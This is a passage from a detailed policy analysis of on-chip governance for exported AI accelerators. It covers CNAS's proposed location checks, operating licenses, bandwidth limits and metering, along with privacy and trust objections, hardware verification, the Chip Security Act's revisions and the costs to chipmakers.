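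The government had offered companies an incentive much like the one CNAS now proposes. Companies normally needed a State Department license to export encryption products, but they could freely export those with key escrow. CNAS wants easier exports for AI chips with approved security features. The offer should be more attractive this time, because software cannot replace an accelerator the way it replaced encryption hardware.

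### CNAS's contrast with the Secure Enclave

In its December 2024 paper, CNAS lists Clipper's key escrow among the mechanisms to avoid. It contrasts Clipper with Apple's Secure Enclave, which it calls "highly reliable" and praises for putting customers' security and privacy first. The technical contrast is sound because Clipper, unlike the Secure Enclave, depended on keeping a copy of the user's secret outside the device. None of the mechanisms CNAS favors needs such a copy.

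The comparison with the iPhone is less reassuring about who has control. Most iPhone owners accept Apple's control over their software because it makes their phones safer and because Apple would lose customers if it abused that control. An operating license mainly serves the government of the country that sold the chip. An AI chip could therefore be as well engineered as the Secure Enclave and still leave its owner dependent on a foreign government.

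### What each mechanism would disclose

The table shows what each mechanism has to disclose, assuming its designers try to disclose as little as possible.

| Mechanism | What it discloses | Who learns it | Who holds the main signing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | That a particular chip is running within a certain distance of a server | The operator of the landmark servers | The chip itself |
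| Operating license | The chip's identity and when it needs a renewal | The license issuer | The chipmaker, a regulator or several parties together |
| Bandwidth limit | Which chips may work together, if the limit uses a list | The exporter | Whoever approves changes to the limit |
| Metering | Totals such as operations, power use and running time | A regulator or cloud company | The chip itself |
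| Proof through a TEE | The facts in the signed statement, such as the size of a training run | Whoever receives the statement from the user | The chip itself |

A location check reveals little about one chip, but the combined results could be sensitive. An organization that checked every chip in a country would have a rough map of the country's AI computing power, which would interest spies and military planners. More precise checks would make the map more detailed. Supporters of location checks speak of placing a chip within about 50 miles (80 km). This would require a nearby landmark server, because at the speed of light in fiber the reply would have to arrive within 0.8 ms. Showing that a chip is not in China usually takes much less precision.

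A license for a fixed amount of work can reveal how busy a chip is. If an owner renews the 87-day license from the earlier example only after 174 days, the issuer can tell that the chip was busy about half the time. A license that expires on a fixed date would not reveal this. Rohlf expects licensed chips to also report their usage to the issuer.

A bandwidth limit that relies on encrypted links could create nearly the same problem as the Clipper chip. If the regulator or manufacturer created the decryption keys and kept copies, it could decrypt any traffic it intercepted, including the parameters of a customer's model. CNAS does not propose keeping copies. The chips could avoid the problem by creating the keys themselves and reporting only how many other chips they had connected to.

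Metering discloses the most about a company's business. Someone with the readings could work out when a competitor began its largest training run and perhaps when it would finish. A chip would disclose less if it reported only a narrower fact, such as whether a run had stayed below 10^26 operations.

The manufacturer's firmware signing key matters more than any key in the table, because whoever holds it can change how the other mechanisms work. Buyers of existing H100s already have to trust Nvidia with this key, but they can refuse to install an update. CNAS's licenses would take that choice away. Compulsory updates are probably the part of the design that would most worry a foreign government, because an update could add new restrictions to a chip that today only proves its location.

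### Verification without secret monitoring

In January 2024, CNAS wrote that on-chip governance "does not require secret monitoring of users". The claim rests on the trusted execution environment (TEE). The chip's user runs an agreed program in the TEE to produce a signed statement for verification, and can read the statement before sending it to anyone.

Being open about the monitoring does not make it voluntary. The same report says that operating licenses would be useful if a chip's user "refuses to participate in a legally required verification process". The user would know about the monitoring but could refuse it only by giving up use of the chip. A government may have good reasons for such a rule, as it does for tax audits, but openness alone will not satisfy buyers who object to surveillance.

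The user also has to know what the program in the TEE does. If its developers publish the source code, anyone can compile it and compare its fingerprint with the one in the chip's attestation. This check doesn't cover the firmware and circuits underneath the program, which come from the chipmaker. A dishonest chipmaker could design them to report the expected fingerprint while doing something else.

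Such a chip could also hide stolen data in its ordinary replies. Each reply to a location check might include 32 bytes that look random, as parts of a digital signature do. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes, so hiding all of it would require more than six billion replies, or about seven years if 100,000 chips each replied once an hour. But a typical encryption key is only 32 bytes long and would fit in a single reply. Anyone who had already copied the encrypted model could then use the key to read it.

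The data center's operator can limit this danger because every message must pass through its network. The operator can record the replies and block any that are longer or more frequent than the check requires. This is a good reason to publish the exact message format and keep the messages as short as possible. A general monitoring tool that sends large encrypted reports to the manufacturer is much harder for the operator to inspect.

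### China's inquiry into the H20

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked for an explanation and supporting evidence. The summons came about two weeks after the US government had allowed H20 sales to resume.

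Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and disabling them remotely. The regulator also mentioned US lawmakers' calls for tracking features on exported chips. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act that May. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would give anyone remote access or control.

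Neither news report describes any technical evidence of a back door in the H20. The Chinese government also had a commercial reason to encourage doubts about Nvidia, since it wants Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Still, its complaint drew on public statements by Americans. Beijing could use proposals for on-chip controls as an argument against American chips before any law required such controls.

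### Nvidia's statement against kill switches

Days later, Nvidia published a fuller response, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes Reber as a former US government cybersecurity official. The response addressed American policymakers as well as foreign buyers. It denied that Nvidia's chips had such features and argued that they never should.

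Reber mainly argues that a built-in control creates a single point of failure, which would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Good security instead uses several layers of protection, so that one flaw cannot compromise a whole system. Reber cites Clipper as a historical example and compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake.

The argument is strong against operating licenses. A hacker who took over the issuer's servers could block renewals for thousands of data centers, and the owners could do little to stop it. Requiring several parties to sign each license would make forgery harder but would not prevent an attacker from blocking renewals. However, Nvidia's own firmware signing key is also a single point of failure, so its current chips do not fully meet the standard in the statement.

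The argument is weaker against location checks. Reber's objection to a "good" secret back door does not apply to a published procedure that buyers know about. The statement also exempts optional software that the user controls, such as a phone-finding service. A location check can be software of this kind, and it can work without stopping the chip.

Nvidia has since moved away from the idea that such software must be optional. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialize in AI computing) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that these companies must use it to prove where their GPUs are. The tool is very different from a kill switch, but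 these customers can no longer freely decline it. Nvidia evidently thinks it can require location checks without driving them away.

### Objections to location checks

The Tech Policy Press critique, by a government relations strategist, warns that location features would expose chips to targeted attacks and could "broadcast sensitive locations". It adds that honest companies would bear the work of complying while smugglers found ways around the rules. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* agrees that chips that contact a remote server give attackers another way in.

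The security concern is reasonable, because any software that accepts messages from the internet may have a bug. But a delay check needs very little code, and Nvidia's chips already do something similar for remote attestation. The data center could also filter incoming messages so that only those of the right form reach the chips. The filter would add a little delay, which would make each chip look slightly farther away.

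CSIS is more concerned about trust. It notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or dropped plans to buy the American F-35 fighter, partly because of concerns about US control through embedded software. It says European and Asian companies responded to Clipper by marketing their products as more private, and expects foreign chipmakers to do the same if American chips include tracking. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, said in Marketplace's *Should the U.S. put location trackers on AI chips?* that many buyers would "rightly" be uncomfortable with the surveillance.

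CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies to most of these objections. The group, an affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, defines a back door as hidden, undocumented access, and says the location software would be transparent and controlled by the chip's owner. It says the software could not read a customer's data or models, slow a chip down or turn it off. It also rejects the comparison with Clipper because a location check needs no new hardware, gives no access to private communications and does not depend on a classified program.

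The reply to privacy concerns is that Nvidia's customers already collect information more revealing than location, such as each chip's power use and temperature. Companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

Most of this is convincing for a simple delay check, except for the promise of owner control, since a smuggler who controlled the software could switch it off. Keeping the data with companies may also do little to reassure foreign buyers. The company would often be Nvidia, which has to obey American law, and a future administration could demand more information. CSET's proposal to have a certified third party run the servers would address Nvidia's conflict of interest, but buyers who distrust the US government would still have doubts because BIS would certify the third party.

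Some buyers might prefer an on-site audit to a location check. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows audits as an alternative, but the Commerce Department would choose the method. An audit would avoid any new internet connection, but it could disclose more because the inspector would see the building and its equipment.

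The objections about kill switches and coercion apply to operating licenses and to any location check that disables chips that fail it, but not to a check that only reports a result. The F-35 is also a better comparison for a license, because its buyers were worried about control. The objections about hacking and the exposure of sensitive sites do apply to location checks, though careful design can reduce both risks. Distrust of future updates applies to every mechanism that relies on firmware the buyer can't inspect or refuse.

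### How a buyer could check a chip

In *Trusted Chips*, CSIS distinguishes security, which depends on technical controls, from trust, which depends on a relationship. It argues that the phrase "trusted chips" confuses several goals. Keeping certain products from a country's adversaries through export controls is an outbound problem, while ensuring that imported chips are safe is an inbound one. On-chip governance connects the two, because a feature that helps the United States control its exports gives buyers a safety concern about the chips they import.

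An open design for the security module, such as Caliptra, would help because outside experts could examine its circuits and firmware for undeclared functions. Nvidia is unlikely to publish the design of a whole GPU, which is its most valuable intellectual property, but it could let auditors study the relevant parts under a confidentiality agreement. The auditors would also have to review every firmware update, since an update could add an undeclared function.

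Buyers could also ask for a say in updates. If a chip accepted only firmware signed by both the manufacturer and an independent auditor, neither could secretly change the chip's rules alone. But a slow or uncooperative auditor could delay an urgent security fix.

An audit of the design does not prove that the finished chip matches it. Someone could add a hardware Trojan, a small malicious circuit, during manufacturing. *T-TER* (2019) explains that chip designers and governments have to trust the few companies able to make the most advanced chips not to insert one. Defenses either detect a Trojan after manufacturing or design the chip beforehand so that a Trojan is hard to insert. *T-TER* proposes a defense of the second kind, which arranges the chip's wiring so that tampering would leave evidence. Its review found only three earlier defenses of this type.

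These preventive defenses protect an honest designer from a dishonest factory. A buyer in China or Malaysia may be more suspicious of the designer, who could put a malicious circuit in the original plans. That buyer would need an independent review of the plans and a way to check that finished chips match them.

One way to make the comparison is to take chips apart and photograph their circuits under a microscope. If someone had altered one chip in ten, a random sample of 30 would miss every altered chip only about 4 percent of the time (0.9^30). At $50,000 per chip, the test would destroy $1.5 million of hardware, which a large data center could afford. But a sample of that size would be very unlikely to include a single altered chip among thousands. The comparison itself would also be difficult, because an H100 has 80 billion transistors. Examining only the security module would be much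 easier but would not show that the rest of the chip was harmless.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), by Ilhan, Caleb Withers (a co-author of CNAS's January 2024 report) and colleagues, surveys these problems from design through manufacturing. It concludes that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends combining several, with the strictest checks on the chips that would do the most harm if compromised. AI accelerators would be obvious candidates. The paper also suggests neutral verification bodies, and ways of sharing manufacturing data that protect companies' secrets.

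The aim is to make trust in hardware "measurable rather than assumed", including between rival countries. Instead of relying on Nvidia's assurances, a buyer would have evidence about how likely an undeclared function was to escape detection. A verification body would need access to Nvidia's designs and to the factories that make its chips. China would probably want its own engineers among the inspectors, but the United States has spent years trying to keep advanced chipmaking technology away from China.

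## Incentives, legal mandates and the cost to industry

A chipmaker has little commercial reason to build location checks or operating licenses, because a smuggler's shell company pays the same price as an honest buyer. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, which would have brought sellers about $4.2 billion at an assumed $30,000 each. CNAS wanted to change this mainly by offering chipmakers easier access to foreign markets. Congress has since moved toward a legal requirement that covers much less than CNAS proposed.

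### Promising access to export markets

In January 2024, CNAS recommended "advance export market commitments". The model is a type of contract used for vaccines, in which a government guarantees a market for a product before anyone has developed it. In the chip version, the Commerce Department would publish a list of security features and promise better access to foreign buyers for chips that had them. CNAS suggested three forms the promise could take:

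- leaving countries that are not yet controlled out of future controls;
- relaxing the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China;
- replacing rules for whole countries with rules for particular users and uses.

The plan needs no public money because companies would be rewarded with revenue that export controls would otherwise take away. But a promise about export controls is harder to rely on than a contract to buy vaccines, since a government is unlikely to give up its power to tighten the controls in an emergency. Policy can also change quickly. The Trump administration reversed its halt on H20 sales to China after three months, although Nvidia had not added location verification. If companies expect restrictions to come and go for political reasons, they may see lobbying as a better investment than engineering.

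### A license that depends on the chip

In the December 2024 CNAS paper, Fist, Burga and Chilukuri suggest that BIS apply this idea to export licenses for Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and other countries with a risk of diversion. A version of a chip with secure location verification would get a presumption of approval, and a version of the same chip without it would get a presumption of denial.

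Suppose a cloud company in Vietnam orders 1,000 chips at $40,000 each, or $40 million in total. Suppose also that BIS approves 90 percent of applications for chips with location verification and 10 percent of applications for chips without it. The expected value of the order is $36 million with the feature and $4 million without it. Location verification therefore adds $32 million in expected sales on this order, more than twice the highest estimate of the annual cost of running the landmark servers.

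The incentive depends on the difference between the approval rates for chips with and without the feature. If BIS approved 80 percent of the applications for chips without it, the gain would fall to $4 million. Approving these chips too readily would therefore weaken the scheme, even if BIS never refused a chip that had the feature.

After the sale, the chips would respond to timed challenges from a nearby server. If 400 of them stopped responding, BIS could question the buyer and hold up its next order. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri expect the results to show which companies or countries help smugglers, so the government could target them with bans and sanctions. Other Vietnamese buyers would keep their presumption of approval. The authors would later extend the scheme to tamper-resistant operating licenses and bandwidth limits, which would make a smuggled chip less valuable.

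CNAS presents the proposal as an incentive, but it also works as a threat. CNAS notes that Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates already had a presumption of approval in 2024. The proposal would have given buyers there no new benefit and made it much harder for them to buy chips without location verification. Chipmakers would benefit only if the alternative was a stricter rule for everyone, which CNAS thought likely.

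### Research, standards and a working group

The January report also recommended that the White House issue an executive order creating a working group led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for government and industry. Staff would come from the departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Science Foundation and the intelligence agencies, and a panel from industry and universities would advise on technical questions. The group would aim to get on-chip mechanisms into every export-controlled data-center AI chip.

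CNAS expected chip companies to do most of the research because the features have to work in their products. It wanted public money for parts that outsiders could develop and several companies could use. For example, a specialist laboratory could design a tamper-resistant enclosure without access to Nvidia's chip designs. NIST would publish standards and reference implementations, which are working examples that companies can copy.

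The December paper no longer recommends an executive order. It names existing programs that could pay for the work, including those of DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, and the Microelectronics Commons, a Defense Department program that helps move chip designs from the laboratory to the factory. It also proposes a "grand challenge", a competition that would fund the development of more secure mechanisms. The January report instead recommended a public prize for finding flaws in existing chips, which would show whether their current protection is good enough.

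BIS needs a standard for deciding whether a chip qualifies for a conditional license. "Secure location verification" could mean anything from an optional program to a protected key in a sealed enclosure, and without a shared test, each chipmaker would argue that its own feature was secure enough. The December paper suggests building on FIPS 140-3, NIST's four-level standard for security processors, and on work by the Open Compute Project, an industry group that sets specifications for data-center equipment.

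CNAS also wanted the State and Commerce departments to coordinate with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Buyers would have less reason to switch suppliers if every country that makes advanced chips or their essential parts required the same features.

### What the government took up before the bill

Congress first responded by requesting information. In July 2024, the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill with a section titled "Feasibility of On-Chip Mechanisms for Export Control". According to the December CNAS paper, the section directed the Commerce Department to report on whether further steps were feasible, but it did not require chipmakers to do anything.

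In January 2025, BIS instead issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which relied heavily on "validated end users", companies that BIS vets in advance and allows to receive chips without a license for each shipment. An approved company from the United States or a close ally could keep up to a quarter of its AI computing power in other countries, with no more than 7 percent in any one of them. These conditions resembled CNAS's conditional license, but they applied to the company and its data centers and did not depend on the chip. A location check could have helped BIS verify the percentages, but the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule that May.

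The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan came closer to the CNAS proposals. It recommended that the Commerce Department and White House offices work with industry to explore using new and existing location verification features to ensure that advanced chips were not in countries of concern. This was the first time the administration had adopted the idea as policy, but the plan set no deadline and created no legal duty. It did not propose operating licenses or limits on cluster size.

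### How the Chip Security Act changed

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, as H.R. 3447 in the House and S. 1705 in the Senate. The bill text published by Rep. Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act* (2025), defines a chip security mechanism broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. It also makes an argument like CNAS's, that such mechanisms could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. But the bill's first requirement was narrower. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes legislation, the bill would require covered chips to include location verification within 180 days of enactment.

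The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version on March 26, 2026 (Congressional Budget Office, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, which copies the bill's official record. Three months later, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered another version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The table compares the three versions, using Rehman's quotations from the March text and the full text of Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

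| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification | One of several mechanisms, including audits and delay checks | One of several mechanisms, including audits and delay checks |
| Deadline for it | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS of failed checks and tampering | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Optional |
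| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years | Due after two years |
| Stronger mechanisms afterwards | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The change from a location check to a choice of mechanisms began early. A draft from July 2025 on the House Rules Committee's website already listed on-site audits and certifications by American companies. Under the June 2026 amendment, the Commerce Department would choose from four kinds of mechanism:

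1. Periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips.
2. Periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps secure control of them or from another organization the department considers reliable.
3. A delay check using a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware.
4. Any other method that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips to a forbidden country.

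The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. An American cloud company might only have to certify the chips in its own London data center, while a new company in Malaysia might need a delay check as well as audits. This flexibility would keep costs down for low-risk buyers, but it would also let a reluctant administration choose the weakest option for everyone.

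Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. This is a weakness because smugglers have already staged inspections using dummy servers. Commerce could fix it by requiring surprise visits in its regulations. Rehman also criticizes the text for allowing, but not requiring, the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. Without such a record, the department could not tell whether a company had left chips out of its report.

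The June version also weakens the main requirement. The March text calls for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires it only as far as it is consistent with recommendations that the department itself would send to Congress, so modest recommendations would limit the legal duty.

The amendment sets a tight schedule for writing the rules but allows years for stronger mechanisms. If President Trump signed it at the end of December 2026, the recommendations would be due in late July 2027, the draft rule in late September and the final rule at the end of that December. Commerce would have about three months to collect comments and finish the rule. It could take until the end of 2028 to complete its first study of stronger mechanisms and until the end of 2030 to require them. The one-year deadline should be enough for a software delay check, which IAPS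 thought might take as little as six months.

### The mechanisms left out

The amendment says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's "capability or functionality", and it names kill switches and geofencing as examples. Geofencing here means restricting a chip according to its location. The clause therefore excludes most of what CNAS proposed beyond location checks:

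- **Operating licenses** stop or slow a chip when they expire, so they hinder its functionality.
- **Bandwidth limits** make chips less useful for training large models. The amendment also exempts network switches, the equipment that could enforce a limit from outside the chip.
- **Metering and proof of training** would not hinder the chip, but they do not show where it is, and the first requirement concerns only diversion.
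- **Limits on gaming cards** fall outside the amendment because it covers only products designed or marketed for data centers.

The amendment only prevents anyone from reading this law as an instruction to require these mechanisms. It leaves the department's other export powers unchanged, and chipmakers could still add the mechanisms voluntarily. But a BIS official who wanted to require operating licenses would have to explain why Congress had excluded them from the law on chip security.

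The amendment also does not direct Commerce to require location verification that needs physical changes to the chip. A delay check on existing chips needs no such changes, but a new security module to protect the key would, so the amendment leaves Commerce to decide whether to require one. The study of stronger mechanisms could inform that decision. It would examine ways to prevent tampering and estimate what it would cost an attacker to defeat each mechanism on a large scale. A government would need those estimates before relying on any of the CNAS designs, and Petrie and Aarne could not estimate the cost of breaking an enclosure.

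The bill also leaves out almost all of the safety argument. It does not apply to chips in the United States, so it would provide no information about the largest American training runs. Its verification powers might help a future treaty by establishing who has which chips abroad, but a treaty on training would also need the measures the bill omits.

### The defense bill in December 2026

Supporters want to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defense policy. Congress has passed this bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to pass than one voted on alone. The House had not passed the Chip Security Act as a separate bill.

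The negotiations had begun by late October 2026, when White House officials gave congressional staff feedback on possible export measures, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*. They became much more urgent in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly stepped down after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Jensen Huang has told the Senate that he never gave her confidential information.

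Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that lawmakers then pressed for at least four chip bills, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a "developing consensus" on limiting exports to China. Three were still in the negotiations in early December:

- **The Chip Security Act** would require companies to keep track of exported chips.
- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It also covers remote access to chips in foreign data centers.
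- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed the measures for the first time on December 3, according to Politico reporting cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills in the defense bill. As of December 4, the leaders had not released the bill's final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

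The Chip Security Act was therefore close to passage but not yet law, and its final terms could differ from those of the June amendment. It could also still fail. The previous year, Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded lawmakers to remove a similar export measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the 2025 defense bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). He made this informal guess on the day of Scott's endorsement, and it was not specifically about the Chip Security Act.

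### Is the requirement feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (quoted in Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

The word "untested" was partly fair. Researchers had run a delay check on an H100, and Nvidia had demonstrated its own location software, but no one had publicly tested such checks against smugglers who had the chips and wanted to cheat. "Potentially infeasible" is much harder to defend. By then the drafts allowed audits, which companies already perform, and Nvidia has since made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some foreign customers. Foster's account of what Nvidia said privately also undermines the objection.

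The risk of design delays is a stronger objection to the wider CNAS program than to the bill. A major change to a processor can take Nvidia about three years, so a rule that required new hardware within a year could keep new products off the market. The June amendment does not require hardware changes for location checks, so it avoids this problem. Delays could still occur if Commerce later required tamper-resistant chips, although companies would then have up to four years from enactment to prepare.

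### Liability for missing chips

A location system could also increase a chipmaker's legal risk, since exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations. If 400 chips stopped responding to location checks and the company then sold the same buyer another 1,000, the company would find it much harder to claim ignorance.

The June amendment treats any breach of its rules as a violation of US export control law. It lets the Commerce Department demand information from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. Companies that only manufacture chips, such as TSMC, would be exempt from the security requirements themselves. If the department chose to require reports of failed checks, it would have to give companies a reasonable time to investigate and make repairs.

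Despite these protections, the amendment has no safe harbor clause to protect a company that followed the rules in good faith but was deceived by a smuggler with a copied key. Commerce could specify in its regulations how much checking is enough. This would protect careful companies while keeping the extra responsibility that the bill's supporters want, because a company that ignored obvious warnings would still be liable.

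### What the requirements would cost

The Congressional Budget Office estimates that BIS would need ten more full-time employees at an average of $240,000 each a year, or $12 million between 2026 and 2031. They would write regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate has no separate allowance for investigating chips that fail location checks. In the earlier example of a million chips with 10,000 innocent failures a month, each of the ten employees would have a thousand false alarms a month to investigate.

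The office did not estimate what the security mechanisms would cost chipmakers. Federal budget rules do not count conditions for getting an export license as mandates on private companies, so the office left out the cost of meeting them. It considered only what companies that do not need a license would spend on providing information, and expected the total to stay below $214 million a year, the threshold at which a private mandate counts as large. Because that threshold is set by law, it gives little indication of the likely cost.

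The location checks would probably be cheap to run, but lost orders could cost far more. Losing 0.125% of $10 billion in foreign sales would cost as much as the highest estimate for a year of landmark servers. No published study has measured how many buyers would refuse an American chip because of a location check, or how that number would change if the chip also needed an operating license.

Most of the sales at risk are outside China. Faisal reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would cover exports to every foreign country, including close allies. Buyers in Europe and the Gulf can refuse the new requirements more easily than smugglers can.

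Those buyers would have few alternatives at first. Nvidia, AMD and Intel would all have to follow the same rule, so customers couldn't avoid it by switching between American suppliers. Huawei is the obvious alternative, but even Chinese developers, who had the most reason to switch, had barely begun to do so by early 2025. This makes large losses unlikely while advanced chips are scarce. The risk would grow if Chinese companies began producing good accelerators in volume, since their customers would not have to accept American checks.

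Huang makes the industry's strategic case in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, arguing that the United States is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". A country that buys American chips also tends to use American software, and switching later is expensive. Janet Egan, a senior fellow at CNAS, rejects one version of this argument in *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, calling it an illusion that sales can trap China in the American system. Beijing's restrictions on the H20 support Egan's view. The argument is more persuasive for countries such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, which have no major chip designer to protect.

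As a safeguard for the industry, the June amendment would require Commerce to compare foreign and American chips every year and allow it to waive the requirements if they placed an "undue burden" on American competitiveness. Commerce would also have to find that the requirements conflicted with national security and that its other powers could not deal with the foreign competition, then give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions make a waiver difficult to justify, but the annual comparison could provide some of the missing evidence about lost sales. An earlier report, due 210 days after enactment, would analyze the costs of the mechanisms before Commerce drafted its rule.

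The bill offers chipmakers less in return than the advance export market commitment CNAS had proposed. Commerce would only recommend ways to make export rules more flexible for chips with the new features, and would not have to approve any additional sales. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to increase the number of license applications that BIS denies, which could discourage companies from supporting on-chip security.

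Supporters answer that the government should not have to pay companies to help enforce the law. An endorsement by the advocacy group FDD Action, *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), says the bill would make existing controls more effective against smuggling. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The supporters' argument is reasonable for a cheap location check but less convincing for costlier features such as tamper-resistant enclosures, which chipmakers would have to develop themselves and might design poorly without a commercial reason to make them work.

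### Renting chips to China instead of selling them

In *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*, Egan and Lennart Heim, a co-author of RAND's 2024 paper, propose a way to keep control of chips without building new restrictions into them. They argue that selling chips outright reduces the American lead in AI for little benefit. If a Chinese company rents computing power instead, the chips stay in a data center outside China and the cloud company can stop the service.

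The rental contract serves much the same purpose as an operating license because it expires and the cloud company can refuse to renew it. Customers never have physical access to the chips, so they cannot extract a key or cut open an enclosure, which avoids the hardest engineering problem in the CNAS design. The cloud company can also read the chips' power use and operation counters directly, so it does not have to trust reports from a hostile owner.

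A cloud company can decide before each training run whether to rent out its chips, whereas a seller can refuse only before the sale. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 32,000 chips working for 90 days. Renting the chips would cost about $210 million at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Buying them at $50,000 each would cost $1.6 billion, but the owner could then repeat the run about 20 times over five years without the seller being able to refuse.

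A customer in China who rents chips can download a finished model in hours over a fast connection. Cutting off the account afterwards prevents the next training run but leaves the model in China. Renting is therefore a poor substitute for a ban if the goal is to stop China from training advanced models at all.

It also depends on the cloud company knowing its customers. A Chinese developer could rent through a shell company or divide its work among several providers. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia now requires cloud companies that specialize in AI to hand over customer lists before it allocates chips to them. Such lists would help investigators find suspicious customers, but a shell company can appear on a list under a false description.

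US policy is now making renting harder too. Under the November 2026 BIS rule, a data center needs a license to provide Chinese companies with computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100s. Faisal reports that data centers already above the limit have until February 17, 2027. In 90 days, 760 H100s could perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, roughly one-fortieth of the run in the example. Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia computing power abroad because they feared further restrictions.

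BIS could still approve large rentals under the licensing requirement, on condition that the cloud company checked its customers, recorded how they used the chips and kept the power to stop a run. That would put Egan and Heim's idea into practice under existing law. Some of CNAS's proposals would still be needed. A location check could help show that the chips had stayed in the data center, and a trusted meter could let BIS verify the cloud company's records. The operating license and the strongest tamper protection would matter much less, because the customer would never have the chips.
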